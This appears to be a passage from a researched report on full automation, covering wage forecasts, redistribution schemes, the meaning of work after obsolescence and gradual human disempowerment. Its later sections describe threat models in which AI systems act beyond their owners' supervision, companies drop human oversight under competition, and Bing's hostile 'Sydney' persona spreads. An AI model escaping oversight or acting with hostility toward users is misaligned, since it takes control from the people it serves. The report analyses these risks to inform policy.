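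The 85% and the 30% are assumptions, so 4.5% is an illustration and not a guaranteed minimum. If labor's share is 60% now and fell to 4.5%, output would have to grow more than thirteenfold before workers earned as much in total as they do today. The historical evidence is also limited, because it comes from a period when machines could not do most service jobs. It shows what people buy when they get richer, but they may choose differently once a machine can teach or care for them.

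### Partial automation

Wages could also rise for a long time before machines can do everything. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, studied the United States and eleven other industrialized countries and concluded that further automation should raise wages in all of them, even as labor's share of income fell. They estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Their data come from economies that still needed people for much of the work, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if that changed.

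The gains might be very uneven. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would have.

Employment could also collapse without average pay falling. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and expand like capital. Adding more of it reduces human workers' total income if it is a close enough substitute for them, but raises that income if it is a poor substitute. Near full automation, total labor income can shrink because fewer jobs are left for people, while average pay in those jobs stays the same or rises.

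Edhan and Hellman also consider whether automation could undermine its own funding. Workers' savings help pay for new machines, so if automation destroyed wages too quickly, there might be less money to build more machines. This might protect workers only temporarily, because once the owners of machines save enough from their own income, automation can continue without workers' money. Edhan and Hellman call this point "breakaway".

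### Barnett's estimate of starvation wages

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett gives a roughly 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will do so within a century. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute these figures to economic models, but Barnett introduces them with "I would guess" and does not calculate them from anything.

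He uses a simple model to explain why wages might fall. Output is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where L is labor, including AI workers, K is capital, W is land and A is technology. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output. If labor and capital both grow tenfold and land stays the same, the wage falls by a factor of 10ᶜ. If c were 0.1, an invented value, each tenfold expansion would cut wages by about 21%.

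Better technology could easily offset a loss of that size, since A would have to rise by only 26% for each tenfold expansion. Barnett accepts that innovation might keep wages high for many years. But he argues that it cannot continue forever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the shortage of land and energy would push wages down.

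Before the Industrial Revolution, the same pressure held wages near subsistence, but wages could not stay much lower for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. AI workers do not need food, so if they can do the same work using less energy than a human body needs, their numbers can keep growing after human wages have fallen too low to live on.

The argument about physical limits gives little support for the dates, since Barnett believes humanity is still far from those limits. For the next few decades, he relies more on the possibility that AI workers will multiply faster than the factories, roads and other equipment they need. That would push down wages early, but AI might also help build the equipment. The 1 in 3 figure reflects his view of whether the number of AI workers will outpace the supply of equipment.

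### Why low wages need not mean poverty

Barnett also says he does not expect people to starve, because wages are only one source of income. Suppose an economy produces $60,000 per person per year and 60% of this goes to labor, so labor income is $36,000 per person. If full automation then raises output to $600,000 per person and cuts labor's share to 1%, labor income falls to $6,000 per person. The $30,000 loss is 5% of the new output, so a transfer of 5% of output would make up the average loss.

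How easy this is depends on how much output grows:

| Output per person | Labor's share | Labor income per person | Transfer needed to restore $36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 60% | $36,000 | None |
| $600,000 | 1% | $6,000 | 5% of output |
| $120,000 | 1% | $1,200 | 29% of output |
| $60,000 | 1% | $600 | 59% of output |

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect output to grow at least tenfold and conclude that automation will probably make most people much better off. Their company promotes the full automation of work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But a transfer of 5% would be small by present standards, since governments in developed countries already spend 15% to 35% of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programs. Even 29% would be within that range, although governments would have to fund it on top of their existing spending.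 The transfer in the last row would be very difficult to fund, because in that case machines replace people without producing any more than they did.

Barnett and colleagues compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and only citizens can receive most welfare benefits. Qatar shows that a group can be rich while other people do nearly all the work, and that doing the work does not entitle anyone to the benefits. Humans would be in the citizens' position only if they kept their legal claim on what the machines produced.

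### Competition for land and energy

The transfer restores people's old income in dollars, but that would not help much if necessities became far more expensive. Suppose a person's food, housing and energy cost $15,000 a year before automation. AI companies then want farmland and residential land for data centers, solar panels and robot factories, and can pay far more for it than farmers or tenants can. If these necessities came to cost $50,000 a year, someone with an income of $36,000 could no longer afford them, even if machines had made phones and films almost free.

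This is harsher than ordinary unemployment because the machines compete with people as buyers as well as workers. A person who could not find a job might grow her own food or join a community that carried on in the old way, but not if she had no land and could not afford to rent any.

Cheaper machine-made goods do not necessarily push up rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and another whose supply is fixed, such as land. In the model, the rent on the fixed good depends on total spending on the automated good, not only on its price. If films became almost free and people spent less on them overall, they would have more money to bid for houses. But if people bought so many more films that their total spending rose, they would have less to bid for houses.

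Korinek and Suh found that a resource in fixed supply can hurt workers even if machines can never do everything. In their original business-as-usual scenario, wages rose forever. When they added a resource such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, wages peaked after about 10 years and then fell, because the shortage held back investment while automation continued. After about 25 years, labor was no longer scarce relative to capital.

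Restrepo argues that even if land becomes the bottleneck, wages and land rents together would still be higher than before AGI. Landowners would gain what workers lost, so someone who owned a fair amount of land could end up better off. An ordinary house might not be enough. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), note that most of a typical American home's value comes from the building or from being near other people. They say the price of the median house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

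### Sharing the output

Many people now own very little that would gain value from automation. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no stocks. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42. They think it could reach something like 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

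One remedy is a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The machines' owners could keep them, but the government would need enough tax revenue to pay for it. Another remedy is to share ownership of the machines. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to Alaska, which puts part of its oil revenue into a public fund and pays most residents a dividend every year. The dividend was $1,884 in 2014, about a sixteenth of the $30,000 in the transfer example, but it shows that a government can pay people from a shared asset whether or not they work. Alaskans voted two to one for the constitutional amendment that the fund required.

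If land and energy become expensive, shared ownership has an advantage over a fixed payment, because people who own a share of the rents receive more as rents rise. But if people received shares as private property, some would sell them and might later have nothing to live on. A public fund would avoid this by keeping the assets in common, but whoever controlled the fund would also control each person's income.

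Governments could also pay for a basic income by taxing what AI needs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers taxes on land and energy, which are easier to measure and monitor than many other things governments could tax. But according to the paper, such taxes might not reduce inequality enough. Officials would also have trouble separating the value of land from the value of what its owners have built on it.

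Trammell and Patel want a highly progressive tax on capital or the income from it. They think the tax would have to be global and that almost nothing else could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both this and their prediction that labor's share will fall to zero, and raises the question of who would actually end up paying such a tax. Korinek and Suh consider slowing automation instead, or reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Either policy could keep wages up, but slower automation would sacrifice a growing part of the output that could have paid for transfers.

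Most of these policies work within one country, which is a serious limitation. Poor countries have often grown quickly by bringing in modern equipment for their large workforces to use. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once capital can replace labor, and each country's income to become roughly proportional to the capital it already has. The government of a country with little capital and no valuable resources would have hardly anything to tax. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance about people without capital to citizens of high-income democracies.

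They also argue that the rich could not block redistribution, because the rich have not stopped governments from taxing and spending on a very large scale. But governments came to tax and spend this much while they still needed people's work, so we can't tell from that history whether people would keep the political power to secure a share if their work were no longer needed.

Whether obsolescence leads to poverty therefore depends on who owns the machines, land and energy, and who decides how to divide what they produce. If most people own almost nothing and those who control the output give them no share, full automation could leave them destitute in an extremely rich economy. People who own enough, or can vote themselves enough, could live well even if their wages were only $5 a day.

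## Can a life go well if nobody needs it?

In the FUTURES Podcast interview *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher distinguishes between the income and the meaning that people would lose with their jobs. A share of what the machines produce could replace the income. Even if that share let everyone live comfortably, it would not obviously replace the meaning, because many people define themselves by their jobs and regard work as their contribution to society.

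Danaher uses the term "contributivist ethos" for the belief that a life has value only if it contributes usefully to society. If this were true, general obsolescence would take the value out of everyone's life, however rich they were. Even if it is false, obsolescence could make people miserable for as long as they believe it.

### Sparrow's objections

Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, makes the fullest case that obsolescence is bad for people, although the rivals he considers are improved humans. He imagines that technologies for enhancing the body and brain improve about as fast as phones and cameras. Some enhancements could not be updated. Parents can edit an embryo's genes only once, and a brain implant might work only if a surgeon fits it in early childhood. Someone born with the best genes available in 2035 would then spend her life among people born with the better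 genes of 2040. Sparrow assumes that this progress does not lead to a singularity, which he doubts will happen.

Danaher finds five main objections in Sparrow's work:

- Competition would become harsher. People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at the height of their powers relative to others. In Sparrow's society they would have two or three years, in their early twenties, and would have to work furiously to prepare for the decades ahead.
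- People would suffer from regret and status anxiety. Whichever enhancement someone chose, a better one would soon appear, and she might always wish she had waited. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, cites evidence that feeling inferior to others distresses people more than feeling superior pleases them.
- Longer lives would mean more years of being outdated. Living to 1,000 is less appealing if society regards you as out of date for 950 of those years.
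- People who wanted a better memory for its own sake would still notice that others had better ones. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's claim that self-esteem nearly always depends on comparison.
- The logic of improvement would be hard to escape. The wish to enhance people starts from dissatisfaction with how they are, so a society devoted to enhancement would find it hard to teach contentment. Even drugs or genes that made people kinder might go out of date when better ones arrived.

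Sparrow describes the result as a collective action problem. Each person gains an advantage by accepting an enhancement, but everyone might prefer that nobody could have it. He therefore thinks governments might be justified in banning enhancements that cannot be updated.

Much of the harsher competition would disappear if everyone had a secure income, because nobody would need to earn a lifetime's money in two years. Sparrow allows that a society without scarcity might be less competitive. If only machines were improving, nobody would regret having been enhanced too early either. But a long life without a role could be just as dispiriting if machines were the cause, and people might still compare their work with a machine's.

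### Losing to machines

Danaher's reply to Sparrow rests partly on his view that losing to other people hurts more than losing to a machine. He compares a factory that closes because its product is obsolete with one that fires half its workers for poor performance. The closure affects all the workers equally and gives them grounds for solidarity, while the firings set them against each other. Danaher claims that people who lose to machines have less reason to feel shame or anxiety, since they have not failed at anything. He does not claim that they will feel none.

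*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), a well-known study of a factory closure, gives his prediction little support. It describes an Austrian village where the textile mill had shut down, leaving about three-quarters of the 478 families with nobody in work. The study found more resignation than solidarity. Villagers had far more time to read, and the library had stopped charging for loans, but borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. However, the villagers were also very poor, and a secure income might have kept them from losing heart.

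AI may also displace people too unevenly to produce solidarity. In the American payroll data, young workers in exposed occupations appear to be losing ground while their older colleagues are not. To a 24-year-old programmer who cannot find a job, this may feel more like being let go by the factory that fired half its workers.

Sparrow gives three reasons why having outdated skills is less serious than having outdated genes. People can retrain, a skill usually matters in only one area of life, and people regard their skills as less central to who they are. The first two reasons would be much weaker if machines became better at nearly everything, so in those respects general obsolescence caused by AI would resemble genetic obsolescence.

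### Danaher's case for welcoming obsolescence

Danaher goes further and argues that people should welcome obsolescence. His first argument is that society often imposes standards that people would be better off without. He imagines a fit young man in Nazi Germany under great pressure to fight for the regime. An older or less fit man, whom the regime considers useless for its aims, might have more freedom to live decently if it left him alone.

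This example shows only that being useless can be good when the purpose is evil. Danaher therefore adds more ordinary examples. People spend years acquiring qualifications they don't want for careers they don't like, because they have to work to survive. The 18th-century writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert thought old age could free women from having to live for other people's opinions. Danaher also draws on the philosopher Brian O'Connor's defense of idleness to argue that even benign standards limit people's freedom if others impose them. People could decide for themselves what to do once nobody expected anything of them.

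A secure income alone would free people from having to work to survive, even if employers still wanted them. Obsolescence would also remove the expectation that they work. Someone who hates his job might find that a further relief, since he could quit without letting anyone down. But a nurse who likes being needed would lose something she valued, and a secure income would have let her quit without making her useless.

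Danaher's second argument is that a "culture of obsolescence" would let people enjoy the benefits of automation without its main drawback. It would not expect people to be productive, and would put games, relationships and the pleasures of food, drink and sex first. Most activities already have value both for their results and in themselves, so people could keep doing many of the same things but value them differently.

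He supports this with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that many goods are internal to particular practices. A baker could earn money in other ways, but she can gain the judgment and touch that go into making a good loaf only by baking. Baking also develops virtues such as patience. On this view, each practice has its own way of being done well, so there is no single scale on which a machine could make a whole human life second-rate.

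MacIntyre limits this variety by requiring that an activity make sense within the story of a person's life and fit the moral tradition of her community. Someone who believes that only productive work matters, and whose neighbors agree, will probably not find fulfillment in baking bread that nobody needs. Danaher thinks a culture of obsolescence would meet both conditions by offering people different life stories and neighbors who respected them.

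### Albert the surgeon

Danaher tests his view on an imaginary man named Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens. Albert trains for twenty years, and just as he finishes, a surgical robot appears that is far better than he is by every relevant measure. Albert chose this standard himself, so nobody can tell him that obsolescence has freed him from other people's demands.

Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but points out that Albert chose from the careers his society offered, in a culture that taught him to seek happiness through a career. In a different culture he might have wanted something else. This reply could help a child who has not yet chosen what to do with her life, but it does little for Albert, whose twenty years are already gone. The same reasoning would also discount a love of games or friendship, which comes partly from a person's culture too, and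 Danaher doesn't discount those.

Surgery is also a harder case for MacIntyre's theory than baking for pleasure. Albert could become very skillful by practicing on a simulator, but part of doing surgery well is healing someone who needs it. If a robot would give the patient a better chance, it would be wrong for Albert to insist on operating himself. So he cannot keep all the internal goods of surgery by doing it as a hobby.

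Albert presumably wanted his patients to recover, and he also wanted to be the one who healed them. With the robot, more of them recover, but he no longer heals them. If he cares about his patients, he has reason to be glad that the robot exists, but he can reasonably be sad about his own loss. A culture of obsolescence might lead fewer people to build their lives around a wish like his, but it could not make the wish foolish.

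### Agents and recipients

Danaher used to be more worried. Humans are both moral agents, who can understand moral rules and take responsibility for what they do, and moral patients, whom others can benefit or harm. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues that automation will make people behave more like patients, because agency weakens without exercise. He compares this future to the film *WALL-E*, in which robots do all the work on a spaceship while the human passengers lie in motorized chairs, eating and watching screens.

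People exercise agency partly through work, where they provide for others and develop virtues. Danaher calls a basic income "agency-denying" in some ways, because people would receive a benefit instead of producing something of value. He concedes that many jobs are miserable and that losing them could free people for more important things, but he expects automation to spread to those things too. An official who refuses a welfare claim because an algorithm recommends refusal, without understanding why, does little more than approve the recommendation. People already let software find them partners and motivate them to exercise, and they may come to leave more personal decisions to it.

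In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, the philosopher Berman Chan replies that Danaher must show that people will largely give in to the temptation to rely on AI too much. This is a fair demand, because having a machine available doesn't force anyone to use it. People still run marathons even though they have cars, but most people in rich countries don't, and convenience has made exercise easy to avoid.

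Danaher's earlier worry is compatible with his later optimism if being useful and being an agent are different things. In a summary of *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher says society should hasten human obsolescence at work, but warns that automation in the rest of life could keep people from achieving things, monopolize their attention and manipulate them. A woman who raises her children, organizes a choir and keeps her promises to friends exercises moral agency even if no employer wants her. She would lose that agency if she let an AI assistant decide how to raise her children and whether to keep her promises.

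### Bostrom's "Deep Utopia"

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a still more extreme case. He supposes that humanity has developed superintelligence safely and used it well. Humans then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

Bostrom distinguishes two problems, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. In "shallow redundancy", machines do nearly all the jobs, but people still have to study to learn something and exercise to get fit. Bostrom thinks a leisure culture could handle this by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life. In "deep redundancy", even efforts at self-improvement become unnecessary. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles while she slept, and AI could edit new knowledge into her brain. Deep redundancy requires much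 more than machines that outperform workers, so people could be economically obsolete for a long time without facing it.

Bostrom offers several ways for people to live well in a world that doesn't need them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* orders these for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Technology could give people constant bliss, and even a feeling of profound meaning. Anyone who considered that cheating could learn to appreciate great art, or enjoy a good cup of tea, which is as pleasant the hundredth time as the first. Those who wanted challenge could climb Everest. An easier way up would not spoil the climb, since people can already imagine going by helicopter and consider that cheating.

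Making a difference to someone else is harder to arrange. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbed Everest, so that the climb would spare someone sadness. The reviewer, Scott Alexander, finds this a little gimmicky and thinks it would be more natural to play for a team that your community cares about. Rituals may work better still, because a robot cannot fast for someone on Yom Kippur, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do that.

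Alexander doubts that all of this would survive. If scientists could calculate exactly how much each person would eventually lift, weightlifting might become dull. Religion might lose its point if people knew for certain which one was true. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without the technology, where a climber who fell could die. Someone would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changed her mind, so Alexander thinks politics might also remain a source of purpose.

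The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces value, which would be impossible if human effort were wholly redundant. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good. He also suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other, so readers cannot tell whether pleasure and beauty would be enough to make up for the loss.

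Bostrom's grandmother example helps show what is wrong with the idea that nobody would need people. A girl who wants her father at her school concert wants him in particular, so a machine cannot take his place by listening better unless she stops caring whether it is him. Human attachments like this could give people a role even in a post-instrumental world, though they do not help someone who has no family or friends.

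### People who do not work now

Research on unemployed people gives some idea of how well people live without work. Unemployment is bad for most of them. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people. The difference was larger in countries with weak unemployment protection, which suggests that money accounts for part of the effect.

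Shame probably accounts for another part of the harm. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used long-running German survey data to follow unemployed people into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose substantially when they retired. Their daily lives changed little, but society no longer expected them to work. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployment in Britain hurt people less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Both findings support Danaher's view that much of the harm comes from the contributivist ethos.

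Retirement itself often seems to be good for people. Simply comparing retirees with workers can mislead, because healthier people may choose to retire at different times from sicker ones. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018) dealt with this in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* by using the ages at which older Americans became eligible for pensions, and found that retirement improved both health and life satisfaction.

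Lottery winners are useful to study because they get their money by chance. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Large wins raised life satisfaction for more than a decade but had much smaller effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health. Most winners do not become idle, however. Cesarini and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or roughly $1,000 a year for a $100,000 win.

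Basic income trials involve smaller sums. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they found work. In a survey near the end, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 in the control group. Only 31% of the recipients and 20% of the control group answered, so the two sets of respondents may have differed in other ways.

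A larger American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that recipients of the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the control group and spent more time on leisure. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller et al., 2024) found that the money reduced stress only at first.

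These studies show that people can live well without a job, and that having no job hurts more when others disapprove. They give much less evidence about a society in which nobody's work is needed. Retired people can look back on a career, and most lottery winners could return to work if they got bored. The trials were temporary, and recipients knew they would need to earn money again. Everyone in these studies also depended on other people's work, and many had friends who talked to them about their jobs.

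A whole society without work might do better than unemployed people do now, because nobody would stand out for not having a job. It might also do worse, because jobs give people a timetable and contact with strangers, and a society that lost all its jobs at once would have to replace both. A little work might be enough to preserve these benefits. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) studied about 71,000 people in Britain and found that moving from no job to one of up to eight hours a week reduced the risk of mental health problems by about 30%, while longer hours brought no clear further gain. If some demand for human work survived, sharing it widely might therefore do more good than letting a few people work full-time.

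### Worth and usefulness

Feeling useless and unhappy would not make someone worth less. Immanuel Kant argued that a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, while a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. Machines that did a bookkeeper's work for $5 a day would lower the price of her labor but not her worth as a person, which never depended on her being the cheapest way to get the accounts done.

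Sparrow draws on the same tradition when he says that obsolescence happens to things. People choose their own ends, while things have the ends that people give them. He worries that genetic enhancement would make each generation like a new version of a product, better than the last. AI does not have to do this, because a company can replace a bookkeeper without redesigning her. But her neighbors could still treat her like an old machine if they valued her only for her output. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher argues that the threat from AI gives people a reason to stop valuing one another only for their output.

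People who are old or disabled have long faced this attitude. Danaher notes that his own definition of obsolescence resembles the social model of disability, which holds that a person is disabled partly by her society's standards and surroundings. A ramp, for example, would let a wheelchair user into a building she otherwise couldn't enter. Similarly, a society could change its expectations to help people whom machines had surpassed.

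Kant based dignity on the capacity to act morally, which leaves the worth of people with severe cognitive disabilities in doubt. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha cannot speak and needs constant care, rejects basing worth on any ability. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she argues that everyone is "some mother's child" and deserves care for that reason. On her view, people would keep their worth however far machines surpassed them.

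In *The Coming of Age* (1970), Simone de Beauvoir condemned societies that discard workers once they are too old to be profitable, but she also thought that old people needed to keep pursuing ends that gave their lives meaning, such as devotion to other people or to a cause. On her view, neither respect nor a pension would be enough to make an obsolete person's life go well.

A person's dignity gives others a moral reason, but not a selfish one, to treat her well when they have no use for her. An employer who mistreats workers he needs may lose their labor, but he could mistreat people he does not need without losing any output.

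## Do people lose political power when their work is not needed?

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could neglect them without running short of money, soldiers or officials. Citizens would have to rely on their votes, legal rights and the goodwill of whoever was in charge. Some writers on AI think these protections would not be enough, and that people would slowly lose control of their societies even if nobody seized power.

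Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that many small decisions to use AI in place of people, each sensible on its own, could cause it, and that it could become permanent.

### How gradual disempowerment would work

Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting. The systems also depend on people, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Even a king whose subjects have no vote has this reason if he wants a large army and plenty of tax revenue.

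| | How people steer it | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Buying, boycotting, striking | Workers and paying customers |
| Culture | Teaching, criticizing, promoting values | Minds to create ideas and pass them on |
| State | Voting, campaigning, protesting | Taxes, soldiers, officials and willing obedience |

Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did the work, the items in the right-hand column would gradually disappear, and much of the left-hand column would then lose its force. A strike hurts an employer only if it reduces production, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. Voting is more robust, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, but somebody still has to carry out the result.

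AI could also make existing problems worse. Some companies already profit from products that harm their customers, and AI might help them do so more effectively.

The economic change would start with income. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If people lost their wages and had no other income to replace them, companies would shift to serving buyers who still had money.

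People could lose influence even if they got richer. Suppose human consumers now account for all of an economy's spending, and their spending doubles while total spending grows a hundredfold. They would live better but control only 2% of spending. AI-run companies might spend most of the rest on computers and power plants. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that rapid growth could hide it. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer get what they need to live.

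If the companies still had human shareholders, power would pass to a small group of people. Kulveit and colleagues think it might instead pass to the AI systems, because they would do too much, too quickly, for their owners to supervise.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs and customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful they could become. This limit would weaken if AI could also create and spread ideas. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and people did most of the writing that kept it in circulation, so the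 example shows that a cultural pattern can pass through machines but not that machines can sustain one without human interest.

Human culture might also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the countries where these peoples live.

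States depend on people for revenue, force and administration. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. Automated police would remove this check, and could also help a government predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. If the laws became too complicated for people to understand, citizens would need AI to explain what their government was doing.

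### How one loss leads to another

People who lost economic power might hope to make up for it through the state, for example with a basic income that could replace their wages. But citizens would then depend on the government for their income just as it stopped depending on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the economic problem would be solved only as long as the state kept serving citizens' interests. Asking the state to protect human culture would create a similar problem, since officials would gain more power over what people read and say.

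Companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that made money by replacing people would have a reason to oppose laws protecting human jobs, and they would have more money to spend opposing them as they replaced more people.

The tobacco example also counts against the argument, because many governments eventually banned tobacco advertising and taxed cigarettes heavily while the industry was still rich. The economy and the state influence each other, and Kulveit and colleagues say only that nothing in these connections automatically favors human interests. Whether the losses would speed each other up depends on how much power people still had when they began to resist.

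### Why competitors would hand over decisions

Even people who saw the danger might find it hard to stop, because of the competitive pressure behind Cotra's obsolescence regime. Suppose two insurers use AI to set their prices. One requires a manager to approve every change, which takes a day. The other lets the AI change prices immediately and wins customers in the meantime. The first insurer may have to drop the approvals to stay in business. Both might prefer a rule that required approvals at every insurer, but neither can afford to be the only one that requires them.

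Governments are in a harder position, because no higher authority can impose a rule on all of them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that a state's power has historically depended partly on its population. If AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce, that power would depend more on how many advanced chips the state had. A government competing with rivals would then have more reason to shift spending from schools to data centers.

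Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Critch and Russell in which competing companies automate to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually they form a closed "production web" in which they mainly supply one another. None of them needs human workers or customers, so none has a commercial reason to avoid harming people.

Competition can favor keeping AI under supervision. An insurer whose AI sold policies too cheaply could go bankrupt, so it has a financial reason to keep checking prices. As long as AI makes expensive mistakes, careful companies may beat reckless ones. But this protects people only from mistakes that the company pays for. The insurer might keep someone to look for underpriced policies long after it had stopped paying anyone to check that customers understood what they were buying.

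Governments have overcome similar pressures before, for example by limiting working hours for every employer at once. Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules that require human oversight of important decisions, but they expect such rules to do little more than delay the problem. The more a rule cost companies, the harder they would try to get around it. Countries that adopted it could also fall behind economically, leaving the strongest economies in countries where people had the least power.

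### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares future governments that live on income from AI with present governments that live on income from oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its money from selling a resource and little from taxing its citizens. Many such countries have repressive governments and poor public services, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, because governments and companies that no longer earned anything from people would lose their incentive to invest in them.

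Three reasons have been proposed for why states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas gave more importance to the individual, growing wealth made it possible to help the poor, and states that educated and freed their people became stronger. AI would probably increase wealth, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. But AI would remove the last reason, since an educated population would no longer make a state stronger.

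Drago and Laine also worry that people would lose the chance to rise in society. Today, rich investors have to pay talented founders and scientists who started with nothing. If money could buy equally good AI workers, the people who were rich when AI took over the work might stay on top permanently. In the best case, they expect something like a much richer but more unequal and static Norway.

### What happened in oil states

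The comparison is useful because researchers have studied oil states for decades. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. Countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but after that, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as those with it. Ross attributes the change to the many governments that took over their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies.

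In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy, although the strength of the association varied a good deal between regions. Ross says the analysis covered 246 estimates from 29 studies.

Researchers have two main explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say in how it governs. It can also pay for police and soldiers to suppress those who do. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that supports the first explanation. Villagers monitored public officials more closely after a treatment involving taxation, but not after one involving a windfall. If a government paid its bills from AI profits, its citizens might therefore watch it less closely, even if it did nothing to stop them.

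*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Some of this may reflect a wider trend toward democracy, so the paper also compares each country with the general trend among oil producers. After 15 years, the countries past their peak had gained about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to that trend. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased, as one would expect if rulers with less oil money could no longer ignore their people.

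Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo found no systematic tendency for it to do so in data going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross replied that an effect should be expected only after governments took control of the oil money, and they found one in the same data for that later period. Lall reached a similar conclusion after correcting for missing data. However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. The evidence favors some effect since about 1980, but many of the countries with the most oil are in the Middle East and North Africa, so the effect of oil is hard to separate from the region's history.

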